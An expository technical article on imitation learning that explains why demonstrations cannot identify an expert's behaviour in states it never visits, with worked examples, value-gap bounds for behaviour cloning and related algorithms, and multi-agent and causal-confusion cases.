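# Expert coverage and the unidentifiability of off-path behaviour in imitation learning

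## Imitation learning and what a set of demonstrations records

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm, the learner, works out how to act from records of an expert acting. The expert may be a human driver, a person steering a robot arm by remote control, or another program. Each record, or demonstration, lists the situations the expert met and the expert's action in each, without any scores. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the aim as performing close to the expert on a measure of success that the learner never observes.

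Demonstrations show what the expert does only in the situations the expert encountered. If a driver never skids, the demonstrations don't show how to recover from a skid, no matter how many hours are recorded. Often this does no harm, because the learner never skids either. But in other settings, especially where several parties with their own interests share an environment, it can make a good policy impossible to learn from demonstrations alone. Coverage describes what share of the situations that matter appear in the demonstrations, and how often. The expert's behaviour in a situation is unidentifiable if the distribution of the data does not determine it, so that no amount of data from that distribution would reveal it.

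People use imitation learning because demonstrating a task is often easier than specifying it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. A person can do this at once but would struggle to write a formula that rewards the right grip. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), imitation is a core part of training the current large robot models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements, and developers often combine it with learning by trial and error. Foster and colleagues also apply the imitation learning framework to language models that generate text piece by piece.

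### States, actions and policies

Imitation learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state according to the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state given s and a. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) states the Markov property, the assumption that gives the process its name, as the condition that the future does not depend on the past once the present state and action are known. The state must therefore contain everything relevant to what happens next. For a car, this includes speed as well as position.

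Each step yields a numerical reward r(s, a). An episode lasts H steps, where H is the horizon, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Some authors instead let the process run forever and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. Then 1/(1−γ) serves as the horizon, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps.

A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in every state s, including states that an agent following the policy would never enter. It is deterministic if it assigns all probability to one action in each state, and it may also vary with the step. Its value J(π) is the average return it earns.

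Such tables get large. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a route recommender with about 200 million states, trained on 110 million recorded routes. The states are road segments and the actions are turns. The system infers a reward function that would explain the drivers' routes and then searches for the best path under it, rather than copying their turns directly. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning. The inference has its own ambiguity, because several reward functions can produce the same routes.

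### Which states the expert visits

The smallest example of the difficulty has three states and two steps. Every episode begins in s0, where one action leads to s2 and another to s1. The expert always takes the action that leads to s2 and never enters s1.

Stating this precisely requires the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each state. Let d_h(s) be the probability that an agent following policy π is in state s at step h. Averaging d_h(s) over the H steps gives d(s), the share of time the agent spends in s. The state-action version, ρ(s, a), is the share of time the agent is in s and takes action a. In the two-route example, the expert has d(s0) = 0.5, d(s2) = 0.5 and d(s1) = 0. A driver who takes the wrong road one time in ten has d(s0) = 0.5, d(s2) = 0.45 and d(s1) = 0.05.

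The occupancy measure is all one needs to compute a policy's value, since

J(π) = H · Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Suppose that being in s2 pays 1 and nothing else pays. The expert then earns 2 × 0.5 = 1 per episode, and the clumsier driver 2 × 0.45 = 0.9.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) uses the occupancy measure to split the states into a visited region, where the measure is positive, and an unvisited region, where it is zero. Applied to the expert, this split separates on-path states from off-path states. A state is on-path if the expert reaches it with positive probability when everyone follows the expert's policy, and off-path if the expert never reaches it that way, though the learner or another agent may. In the example, s0 and s2 are on-path and s1 is off-path.

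A state is off-path only if the expert never enters it, so an on-path state can still be missing from the data. If the expert enters a state in one trip out of 10,000, a set of 100 trips will miss it about 99 times in 100. Collecting more trips can capture that state, but not s1, which the expert never enters. When a policy may change from step to step, the distinction also applies to each step separately. If the expert sometimes visits a junction at step 3 but never at step 7, the demonstrations contain no data for that junction at step 7.

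### Copying by counting

The most common way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as supervised learning, with states as the inputs and the expert's actions as the correct outputs. When there are few enough states to list, the method amounts to counting. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version called MIMIC-EMP, which plays actions in the same proportions as the expert did at each step and state. If the expert turned left on 30 of 40 recorded visits to a junction and right on the other 10, the learner will turn left with probability 0.75.

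A standard measure of how closely the learner matches the expert in a given state is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If the expert turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, while the learner does each with probability 0.5, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

The recipe cannot be applied to a state whose count is zero, because there are no proportions to copy. The learner's table still needs a row for that state, so the algorithm must fill it by a default rule. MIMIC-EMP plays every action there with equal probability.

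This default comes from the programmer, not the data. "Always turn left" or "stop the car" would fit the demonstrations equally well. When the expert is deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues define behaviour cloning so that it may return any deterministic policy that agrees with the expert in every recorded state, whatever that policy does elsewhere. With ten unrecorded states and four actions in each, there are 4^10 such policies, a little over a million.

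The default is harder to see when a neural network replaces the table. Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, such as the share of recorded steps on which its action differs from the expert's or, more often, a logarithmic penalty for giving the expert's action a low probability. Either loss is a sum over recorded states only. The network also produces an output in every unrecorded state, but that output is a by-product of its architecture, its starting weights and the course of training. It may be a sensible guess if the new state resembles recorded ones in the right respects, but that resemblance is the designer's assumption about the world. *Physical AI* notes that a low imitation error does not guarantee a robot's success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets in operation.

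### What the learner may consult

How serious a zero count is depends on what else the learner has to go on. Rajaraman and colleagues separate three kinds of access.

In the most restricted setting, the learner receives only a fixed set of N demonstrations. It cannot try out actions, and it has no information about where an action the expert never took would lead.

The learner may instead have both the fixed set of demonstrations and the transition function. This is common in robotics, where engineers often have a good simulator of the machine but no good formula for what they want it to do. The learner can then compute which states any policy would reach and how often, and it may be able to plan a way back to demonstrated states after a mistake. In the two-route example, the transition function specifies that the second road out of s0 leads to s1, but it does not specify what the expert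 would do there.

The third kind is interactive. The learner acts in the environment for N episodes and can ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that the expert answers with its full set of action probabilities, while Foster and colleagues assume that it answers with a single action. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) explains that this form of access is much more powerful because the learner can ask in states the expert does not visit. If the expert is deterministic, one question in s1 reveals its action there, which no number of demonstrations could do. However, Foster and colleagues note that access to a live expert is costly or infeasible in many applications, and that learning from a fixed set of demonstrations remains the dominant practice. Learning from a fixed set is also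 called "non-interactive" or "offline", and learning with questions is also called "online".

### Several agents in one environment

When several agents act at once, agents other than the learner can also leave the expert's path. In a Markov game, all agents share one state and choose their actions simultaneously. The next state depends on the combination of their actions, and each agent has its own reward function.

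*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a route-recommendation app. The app is a mediator: at each step it observes the traffic and sends each driver a private recommendation. Its developers want it to learn from records of an expert, such as an earlier version of the app. Some drivers always follow the recommendations, but strategic drivers ignore them when a different road suits them better. Ignoring a recommendation in this way is a deviation, which can be written as a rule such as "whenever the app sends me through the tunnel, take the bridge".

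Three notions from game theory describe when drivers have no reason to deviate. Suppose two drivers must each cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. Each crossing takes 10 minutes if they choose different routes and 20 minutes if they choose the same one.

An agent's best response is a policy that does at least as well for that agent as any other policy, with the behaviour of all other agents held fixed. If the first driver always takes the bridge, the second driver's best response is the tunnel. When the other agents' behaviour is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process for the remaining agent.

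In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the other agents' policies, and the agents make any random choices independently. Two drivers are in a Nash equilibrium if one always takes the bridge and the other always takes the tunnel. They are also in a Nash equilibrium, though a worse one, if each tosses their own coin to choose a route. They then take the same route half the time and need 15 minutes on average, but neither can do better by changing policy alone.

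A correlated equilibrium lets a mediator coordinate the random choices. The app tosses a single coin and sends one driver to the bridge and the other to the tunnel. Each crosses in 10 minutes, but a driver who disobeyed would meet the other and need 20. More generally, a mediator's policy is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating while the others follow their recommendations.

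When a game has several steps, checking for an equilibrium requires working out what happens after an agent deviates, which depends on what the mediator recommends next. Tang and colleagues build a two-agent game on the two-route pattern. In s0 the expert recommends the same action to both agents, and if both obey, they move to s2. If the first agent plays a different action, both move to s1 with certainty. The first agent's incentive to deviate therefore depends on what the mediator would recommend in s1. The expert's records contain no recommendations for s1, because both agents obeyed in every record.

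Some entries in a policy copied from demonstrations thus come from the expert's behaviour, and others come from a default. The default entries can matter even to an agent that has not yet left the expert's path. What can a learner find out about states that never appear in the demonstrations, and when does it matter what it can't find out?

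## Why demonstrations cannot identify what the expert would do elsewhere

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it always give the data different probability distributions. Someone with unlimited data could then determine its value from the distribution. If two hypotheses, A and B, give the data the same distribution, no method can tell them apart, however large the sample. A method is a rule, possibly randomized, for turning data into an answer, so its answers also have the same distribution under both hypotheses. If it answers "A" 70% of the time when A is true, it will also answer "A" 70% of the time when B is true.

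In imitation learning, the hypotheses are the policies the expert might have. The data are trajectories, each of which lists the states and actions of one episode. Write S_h and A_h for the state and action at step h. The environment draws the first state from a start distribution μ, the expert draws an action from its policy π, the environment draws the next state from the transition function T, and so on up to step H. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of these draws:

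P = μ(S_1) · π(A_1 | S_1) · T(S_2 | S_1, A_1) · π(A_2 | S_2) · … · π(A_H | S_H).

The probability of a trajectory is a product in which the policy appears only through its action probabilities in the states on that trajectory. Every trajectory through an off-path state has probability zero because of a factor that precedes the state's first appearance, since otherwise the expert would sometimes reach the state. Changing the expert's rule for that state therefore doesn't change the distribution of the data. Trajectories that avoid the state don't contain the altered factor, and trajectories through it still have probability zero.

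*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) sorts policies into classes. Two policies belong to the same class if they agree in each state at every step when the expert reaches it. Unlimited demonstrations identify the expert's class, but not which policy in that class the expert follows.

### Two experts with identical records

The two-route example shows this with one agent and no strategy. Two experts, L and R, both take the road from s0 to s2 and turn right there. They differ only in s1, where L would turn left and R would turn right.

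Suppose a learner starts by giving experts L and R each a 50% chance of having produced the records. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under L divided by their probability under R. Every trajectory is "s0, road to s2, right turn", which has probability 1 under either expert, so the ratio is 1 however many trajectories the learner sees. The odds therefore stay at 50:50, and a learner who started at 90:10 would stay at 90:10.

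This also holds if the experts act randomly. If both turned right in s2 only 70% of the time, any particular set of a million records would have the same tiny probability under L and under R. Tang and colleagues likewise conclude from their two-agent version of the example that a learner with infinitely many samples from the expert's path may still not know what the expert does in states that a deviating agent can reach.

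A better training method does not help either. Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic penalty is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. L and R make them equally probable. Foster and colleagues also prove that the learner's distribution over trajectories approaches the expert's, but L and R produce the same distribution, so a learner could match it exactly and still turn the wrong way in s1.

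### What the demonstrations do determine

On the expert's path the news is good. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if two policies have the same state-action occupancy measure, they visit the same states and choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they visit. They argue by contradiction, but a division gives the same result. Adding up ρ(s, a) over the actions gives d(s), and then

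π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / d(s).

In s0, the expert's occupancy measure is 0.5 for the road to s2 and 0 for the other road. Dividing by d(s0) = 0.5 gives probabilities of 1 and 0. In s1, the formula gives 0/0, so any action probabilities there are consistent with the expert's occupancy measure.

The theorem concerns policies that don't change from step to step. An agent that stays in one state for two steps and chooses left and then right has the same average occupancy measure as one that chooses right and then left, so for policies that vary with the step, one has to match the occupancy measure at each step separately.

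The theorem requires a match on actions as well as states. Bergerault and colleagues construct a two-player game with three states in which the expert pair spends a third of its time in each state. A different pair of policies produces exactly the same state visits but earns an average reward of −1 per step, while the expert pair earns 2/3. A video that showed the experts' states but not their actions would not distinguish the two pairs.

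If the expert visits every state, dividing its state-action frequencies by its state frequencies never gives 0/0, so a learner that matches those frequencies exactly recovers the whole policy. Bergerault and colleagues point out that if the matched policy is a Nash equilibrium, the learner has therefore learned a Nash equilibrium.

### Premises of the argument

The argument relies on four assumptions: the expert's choice in one state is logically independent of its choices in other states, the demonstrations are the only evidence, the set of states the expert visits is fixed, and the expert's choice depends only on the current state.

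#### Free choice in each state

If L were impossible, the learner would not need to distinguish it from R. A learner may have reason to think L impossible, or at least unlikely. Suppose it believes with probability 0.8 that a driver turns the same way at both junctions, but at first has no idea which way. It then starts by assigning a 50% chance to the expert turning right in s1. The first record of a right turn in s2 raises this to 80%, and a million more such records leave it there. The records rule out drivers who turn left in s2, but they don't change the odds between L and R, which were 1:4 before any data arrived.

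Stronger restrictions on the policy class can fully determine what the expert would do off the path. Foster and colleagues analyse several policy classes, including one in which a single list of weights, applied to features of the state and action, sets the action probabilities everywhere. If on-path data determine all the weights, they also determine the policy off the path. For example, if a driver's braking force is known to be a straight-line function of speed, the learner can calculate the force at 90 kilometres per hour from the forces at 30 and 50.

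Even here, the on-path states must vary enough to determine each weight in the rule. If the rule has a separate weight for ice and the driver never meets ice, that weight remains unknown. The demonstrations also cannot confirm that the rule is a straight line. If nobody records the driver above 80, a driver who follows the line up to 80 and brakes much harder above that leaves the same records as one who follows it at every speed. The learner has to assume how the expert's choices in different states are related. Assumptions about the expert's rationality, or about the similarity between states, serve the same purpose.

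#### No other evidence

Learning more about the environment does not help the learner distinguish L from R. The transition function contributes the same factor to a trajectory's probability under both, so it cancels from their likelihood ratio. A learner with a perfect map of the roads would still assign each a probability of 50%. Lazzati and colleagues give their learner a second set of trajectories, collected by a policy that explores more widely. From these, the learner can find out where the unused roads lead, but the choices in them are not the expert's.

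Asking the expert what it would do in s1 does settle the question, as would a rulebook that the expert is known to obey.

#### A fixed set of visited states

A state that the expert enters once in a million episodes is on-path, and L and R would produce different distributions if s1 were such a state, though it could take many episodes to see the difference. A million episodes contain at least one visit with a probability of about 63%, and about 3 million raise this to 95%. A state with visit probability p needs about ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1−p)) trajectories for the chance of missing it to fall to δ. Lazzati and colleagues find the same expression, up to logarithmic factors, for the number of trajectories needed to see everything the expert does, with p set by the expert's rarest state and action. This number grows without limit as p approaches zero, and no number of trajectories is enough when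 p is zero.

One visit to a state shows what a deterministic expert does there. If the expert randomizes, estimating its action probabilities to within about 5 percentage points could take a hundred visits, or about a hundred million episodes if the expert reaches that state once per million episodes.

An expert that sometimes errs is more informative than a perfect one. Suppose L and R each take the wrong road out of s0 in one episode in a hundred, and turn the wrong way in s1 on one visit in a hundred. A thousand episodes then contain about ten visits to s1. A left turn there is 99 times as probable under L as under R, so seeing a single left turn moves the odds from 50:50 to 99:1 in favour of L.

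In this case, the learner identifies a policy that includes the errors, with probability 0.99 for one road and 0.01 for the other. To recover what the expert meant to do, the learner must also assume that slips are rarer than intended actions. Errors also give thin coverage of states far from the usual path. If reaching a state takes ten independent slips in a row, the expert gets there on average once in 10^20 episodes. Such a state is formally on-path, but in practice the expert's behaviour there is as unknown as it is in s1.

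In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe a favourable setting in which the demonstrator visits every state with some small probability. They speculate that this setting is relatively common in real applications. If the expert never visits some states, they note that a learner that reaches one of them by error has effectively no way to recover without access to the expert.

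Whoever collects the data can also change which states are visited. Starting some episodes in s1 would put s1 on the path, because μ would then give it positive probability.

#### Choices that depend on the current state alone

An expert's actions often depend on past events as well as on what it currently observes. *Chronos* (2026) concerns robot manipulation tasks in which the same camera image and arm position call for different actions after different histories. A closed drawer looks the same before and after the robot has put a cup inside. One way to handle this is to treat the whole history as the state, as *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) does. The future then depends only on the state by definition, and the identification argument still holds with histories in place of states.

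The learner's position is worse if the expert's actions can depend on history. Suppose the road through s1 eventually joins s2. The state s2 is on-path, but the history "s0, s1, s2" is not, and an expert might drive more cautiously in s2 after a detour. The learner can use the records from s2 after arriving through s1 only if it assumes that history is irrelevant. Similarly, an expert that reaches s1 through its own mistake may act differently there than if someone else had forced it into s1.

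A learner also needs more data on the path when the expert has memory. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) considers an expert that plays one fixed action until the last step and then chooses based on everything that has happened. With S states and H steps, (S−1)^(H−1) − 1 trajectories can be too few to match this expert's behaviour closely, even if the learner knows the transition function. For 11 states and 7 steps, this is 999,999 trajectories.

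A related premise is that the records contain everything the expert acts on. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) observes that much work on imitation implicitly assumes the learner and expert have the same information about the state. Suppose a daily traffic report lists the bridge as jammed on half the days and the tunnel on the other half. One expert avoids the jam and another drives into it. Both take the bridge half the time, so if the records omit the traffic report, nobody can use them to tell the experts apart, even in a state that both visit every day.

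In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) consider demonstrations that omit some of the information the expert used. They prove that a learner without rewards cannot rule out any of the policies that the demonstrations fail to distinguish, since each is optimal under some reward function. If the omitted information also has a different distribution in the demonstrations than in deployment, one of these policies can be the best possible and another the worst.

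*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) shows that the policy the learner needs can be identified despite a hidden variable if that variable stays the same throughout each demonstration and there are infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length. The result assumes that the process is recurrent under the expert, meaning that the expert returns to each state again and again, so there are no off-path states.

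### Sampling error

A learner can lack knowledge of the expert for other reasons, some of which more data can fix. The most familiar is sampling error. In the analysis by Rajaraman and colleagues, it causes a loss in episodes that reach a state missing from the dataset by chance. More demonstrations fix this if the expert sometimes visits that state. How fast the loss shrinks is a separate question from identifiability.

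A state the expert never visits and one it visits rarely may both have a count of zero in a dataset. If 10,000 episodes include no visit to a state, we can say with 95% confidence that the expert enters it in fewer than about 3 episodes in 10,000. No finite sample can show that the rate is exactly zero.

### Ambiguous rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning has a separate identification problem, because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the two-route example, the expert's route is consistent with a reward of 1 or 5 for being in s2, and also with a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all routes equally good. Neither more demonstrations nor knowledge of the expert's policy in every state would remove this ambiguity, although knowing the full policy would settle what the expert does off-path.

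Inferring a reward function from the visited states does not determine what the expert would do in s1. Suppose s2 gives a reward of 1 and one of the turns in s1 gives 0.5. Going to s2 is the better choice whichever turn is rewarded, so both reward functions explain the records. However, one makes L's left turn optimal in s1 and the other makes R's right turn optimal.

Lazzati and colleagues count a reward function as compatible with the expert if the expert earns the highest possible return from its starting state, regardless of how it would behave in states it never reaches. An older, stricter definition required the expert to be optimal in every state. They prove that the set of reward functions meeting that definition cannot be learned when the data cover only part of the environment.

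They also show how little the expert's records alone can establish about rewards. Imagine a driver who pays a toll to reach a faster road. Without data on the free road, the learner cannot exclude that it leads to the same place, which would make paying the toll a mistake. The learner therefore cannot rely on the natural explanation, that the driver accepts a cost now for a benefit later. A reward function is certain to fit, wherever the untaken roads lead, only if it gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as every alternative. Lazzati and colleagues remark that this brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behaviour cloning, with the same limitations. If the learner knows that the free road leads somewhere else, the natural explanation becomes available again.

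### Causal confusion

A learner can also pick up the wrong cue in states the expert does visit. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on rather than when a pedestrian is in the road.

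Suppose a driver's stop lasts 20 seconds and is filmed at ten frames a second, giving 200 frames. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of them, when the driver starts to brake and when the driver lets go. Its error rate is therefore 1%, yet a car that followed it would never begin to brake.

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the learner's input in several control tasks and video games. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never matched it. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving simulation in which a policy with access to the car's recent path predicted the expert better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for a policy without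 it, though the margins of error were wide.

Researchers disagree about whether more data would solve this problem. Spencer and colleagues argue that nothing is hidden from the learner in these tests, and that cloning would find the right rule given unlimited data, a flexible enough policy class and an expert that visits every state. They therefore attribute the failures to limited data or a restricted policy class. This seems right for the brake light. The two frames that distinguish the rules occur at every stop, so a learner that can represent the true rule will find it if it sees enough of those frames.

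Other cues are perfectly correlated in the demonstrations. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that should reach for a cup but may learn to locate the cup by looking at a nearby bowl. If the bowl stands ten centimetres to the left of the cup in every demonstration, "reach for the cup" and "reach ten centimetres to the right of the bowl" fit the data equally well. A scene with the bowl anywhere else relative to the cup is an off-path state, and the expert's behaviour there is unidentifiable from these demonstrations. The confusion does no harm while the bowl stays in the same position relative to the cup. Another thousand demonstrations with the same arrangement would not distinguish the two rules, but a single one with the bowl moved would rule one out.

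## A single imitator: no loss with unlimited data, a measurable loss with limited data

A learner that acts alone in the expert's environment does not need to know which way the expert would turn in s1. If it copies the expert exactly in the states the expert visits, it never enters s1 and earns the same reward as the expert. Induction over the time steps proves this for any environment. With limited demonstrations, however, the learner has to guess in the on-path states missing from the data, and one wrong guess can lose it the reward for the rest of the episode.

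### An exact copy earns what the expert earns

Let d_h(s) be the probability that the expert is in state s at step h, and let d̂_h(s) be the same probability for the learner. Suppose the learner's policy π̂ assigns the same action probabilities as the expert's policy π at every state s and step h where d_h(s) > 0, and can do anything elsewhere.

At step 1 the two are equal, because the environment draws the first state before anyone acts. Now suppose they are equal at step h. The expert's probabilities one step later are

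d_{h+1}(s′) = Σ d_h(s) · π_h(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. The learner's probabilities are the same sum with π̂ in place of π. In an on-path state the two policies agree, so the terms are equal. In a state with d_h(s) = 0 both terms are zero, whatever the policies do there. The two sums are therefore equal, and the equality carries over from each step to the next until the episode ends.

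Since the learner visits the same states as the expert and takes the same actions in them, its state-action occupancy measure equals the expert's at every step. The return depends on the policy only through this measure, so the learner earns the expert's average return under every reward function, including one that nobody has specified. The value gap, which is the expert's average return minus the learner's, is zero. It is also zero when the expert performs badly, because the learner then earns the same low return.

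In the two-route example, the learner may turn left, turn right or stop the car in s1. The sum weights each of these choices by d(s1) = 0.

The induction requires the learner to start where the expert starts. If one episode in five began in s1, the default turn there would matter. The transition function must also be the same in both sums, so a policy copied from summer driving may fail on ice. No other agent may act, because T would then include that agent's behaviour and would change if the agent behaved differently than in the demonstrations. Finally, the problem must be realizable, meaning that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, and training must find a policy that matches the expert's on the path. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, a copy is only approximate, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a result that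 the usual classification losses can then fail even for a deterministic expert.

If there are finitely many states and actions, an imitator with unlimited demonstrations can copy the expert exactly in on-path states, because the recorded frequency of each action in each of those states converges to the expert's probability of taking it.

### States the records miss by chance

A finite dataset misses some on-path states. The missing mass is the probability that a new draw from a distribution is not in the sample. Here, it is the probability that the expert, at a given step of a new episode, is in a state that none of the N demonstrations visited at that step.

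If the expert is in a state with probability p, the state is absent from all N demonstrations with probability (1−p)^N, so it adds p(1−p)^N to the expected missing mass. States of intermediate probability add the most. With 10,000 demonstrations, a state with p = 1/100 adds practically nothing because the demonstrations almost certainly include it. A state with p = 1/1,000,000 is almost certainly absent but adds only about 0.000001, because the learner will hardly ever encounter it. A state with p = 1/10,000 is absent 37% of the time and adds about 0.000037.

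Rajaraman and colleagues use the fact that p(1−p)^N is largest at p = 1/(N+1) and never exceeds 4/(9N). With S states and N demonstrations, the expected missing mass at any one step is therefore at most 4S/(9N). For 100 states and 10,000 demonstrations, this bound is 0.44%. Over a 50-step episode, the chance of meeting at least one missing state can be as high as 22%.

In the two-route example the missing mass is zero after one demonstration, because every episode visits the same two states.

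For a deterministic expert, missing states are the only source of loss. The same is true, on average over datasets, for an expert that randomizes, even though the recorded proportions of its actions differ from the true ones by chance. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues compare the learner that plays the recorded proportions with one that always repeats the first action recorded for the current state and step. The two get the same reward on average. The first recorded action is itself a draw from the expert's policy, so the second learner acts as the expert might have acted until it reaches a state with no record.

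### One mistake can cost the rest of the episode

A wrong action can take the learner to a state where it has no records, and it may then go on making mistakes. This is called compounding error, and the classic bound on it comes from a 2010 paper by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε, averaged over the steps and over the states the expert visits, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The value gap is then at most εH², and never more than H.

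Rajaraman and colleagues prove a slightly more general version by splicing policies. The spliced policy follows the expert for the first τ steps and the learner afterwards, so it is the expert when τ = H and the learner when τ = 0. Lowering τ by one changes the policy at only one step, and up to that step it is still on the expert's path. The return changes only if the learner errs at that step, and then by at most the remaining reward, which is no more than H. Adding up the H changes gives at most H times the sum of the error probabilities, or εH².

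The quadratic growth appears in an environment where the first mistake ends all further reward. With ε = 0.001 at each step, the learner loses about 1.25 on average when H = 50 and about 4.9 when H = 100. Doubling the length roughly doubles both the chance of a mistake and the reward lost to a typical mistake.

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which a learner with error rate ε loses on the order of εH². The example shows that the bound can't be improved for an arbitrary learner with that error rate, but not whether a sensible learner would have it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in this example behaviour cloning loses nothing after a single demonstration. To find how much loss is unavoidable with limited data, one has to fix the number of demonstrations and consider the learner that uses them best.

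The two bounds above together limit the value gap for behaviour cloning. The error rate is at most the missing mass, 4S/(9N), so the value gap is at most 4SH²/(9N) when the expert is deterministic. For an expert that randomizes, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound of the same order with an extra factor of log N.

### A worst case for every learner

No other method does better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with an environment in which every wrong guess causes the largest possible loss.

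One of the S states is a trap, which gives no reward and has no exit. In each of the other states, the expert takes one particular action at each step. That action gives a reward of 1, and the environment then draws the next state from a fixed distribution. Every other action gives no reward and leads to the trap. The distribution assigns probability 1/(N+1) to each of S−2 rare states and the remaining probability to one common state. It assigns none to the trap, so the expert never enters it and receives the maximum total reward, H.

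Each rare state has the probability that maximizes the missing mass. At any given step, the N demonstrations miss each rare state with a probability of about 37%, so the missing mass per step is about 0.37 · S/N.

For each state and step, the expert's action is an independent, uniformly random choice among the A available actions. From the data, the learner knows the expert's action in every recorded state. In a missing state, all A actions are still equally likely to be the expert's, as with experts L and R, and the learner cannot tell from the records which ones lead to the trap. Any rule for choosing an action there therefore fails with probability 1 − 1/A, which is at least one half.

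At each step, the learner falls into the trap with a probability of order S/N and loses all reward from then on. As in the calculation with ε, the total loss is of order SH²/N. This is an average over randomly chosen experts, so the learner must lose at least that much when imitating at least one of them.

These missing states are on-path, so the loss is sampling error and more data would remove it. In the same environment, ten times as many demonstrations would cut the chance of missing a given rare state from 37% to about 0.005%. The lower bound falls only as 1/N because it uses a different environment for each N, with rarer states as N grows. It therefore describes the worst environment for a given amount of data, not the learning curve in any one environment.

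### Asking the expert and knowing the transitions

The bound of order SH²/N still applies to an interactive learner, which can ask the expert what to do during its N episodes. If the learner follows the expert's answers, it collects the same kind of records as it would from demonstrations. If it ignores an answer, it falls into the trap and can learn nothing more in that episode. Asking questions therefore can't produce a better dataset than N ordinary demonstrations.

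This depends on the trap. Foster and colleagues define the recoverability parameter μ as the most that one wrong action can reduce the total value if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the trap, μ is as large as H. If μ is small and the learner has a separate rule for each step, asking the expert questions reduces the growth of the value gap from H² to μH. Questions also help in games, where other agents can take the learner off the path.

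Foster and colleagues also construct an environment in which a learner benefits from deliberately leaving the expert's path. The expert never enters one of the states, but visiting it reveals which of two possible experts the learner is copying. A learner that seeks out this state identifies the expert after a few episodes. A learner that has only demonstrations loses on the order of H/N, as does a standard algorithm that queries the expert but does not explore.

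Knowing the transition function helps even in the worst case. In the trap environment, the learner could use it to identify the expert's action, since every other action leads to the trap. In environments where recovery is possible, the learner can use it to plan a way back after a mistake.

Rajaraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called MIMIC-MD. It splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert passes through states missing from the first half and where it goes from there. It then chooses actions in the missing states so that, according to the transition function, the learner's episodes match these estimates as closely as possible. The estimation error is small because the estimates only have to cover episodes that reach a missing state, which are a small share of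 the total. The resulting value gap is at most of order SH^1.5/N.

The same paper gives a lower bound of order SH/N for this setting. In the example behind the bound, the learner stays in the state where it starts, and only the expert's action earns reward. If that state doesn't appear in the demonstrations, the learner has to guess the expert's action at all H steps. Knowing the transitions exactly doesn't help, because the learner can't move to another state.

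The table gives these orders for 100 states, 50 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. The highest possible return is 50.

| What the learner has | Order of the worst-case value gap | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with or without questions | SH²/N | 25 |
| Demonstrations and the transition function, upper bound | SH^1.5/N | 3.5 |
| Demonstrations and the transition function, lower bound | SH/N | 0.5 |

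The constants matter for a forecast rather than a comparison. With two actions, the expected loss in the trap environment is about 2.2, and the upper bound for behaviour cloning, which includes a factor of 4/9, is about 11. The true worst case for cloning lies between these values, well below 25.

A few months later, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) settled how the gap with known transitions depends on the horizon. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, they proved a lower bound of order H^1.5/N that applies with as few as three states.

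The idea is clearest in their four-state version. The agent waits in one state and, at each step, has a 1 in N chance of moving to a fork. One action at the fork leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads permanently to a state with no reward. The expert's choice at the fork varies arbitrarily from step to step. For about a third of the steps, none of the N demonstrations visits the fork, so the learner can't determine the expert's choice at those steps, even though it is known where both actions lead. Some of the unknown choices are good and others bad, so the errors partly cancel, as heads and tails do. The uncertainty about the reward at a late step therefore grows with √H rather than H, and the total over all steps grows with H^1.5.

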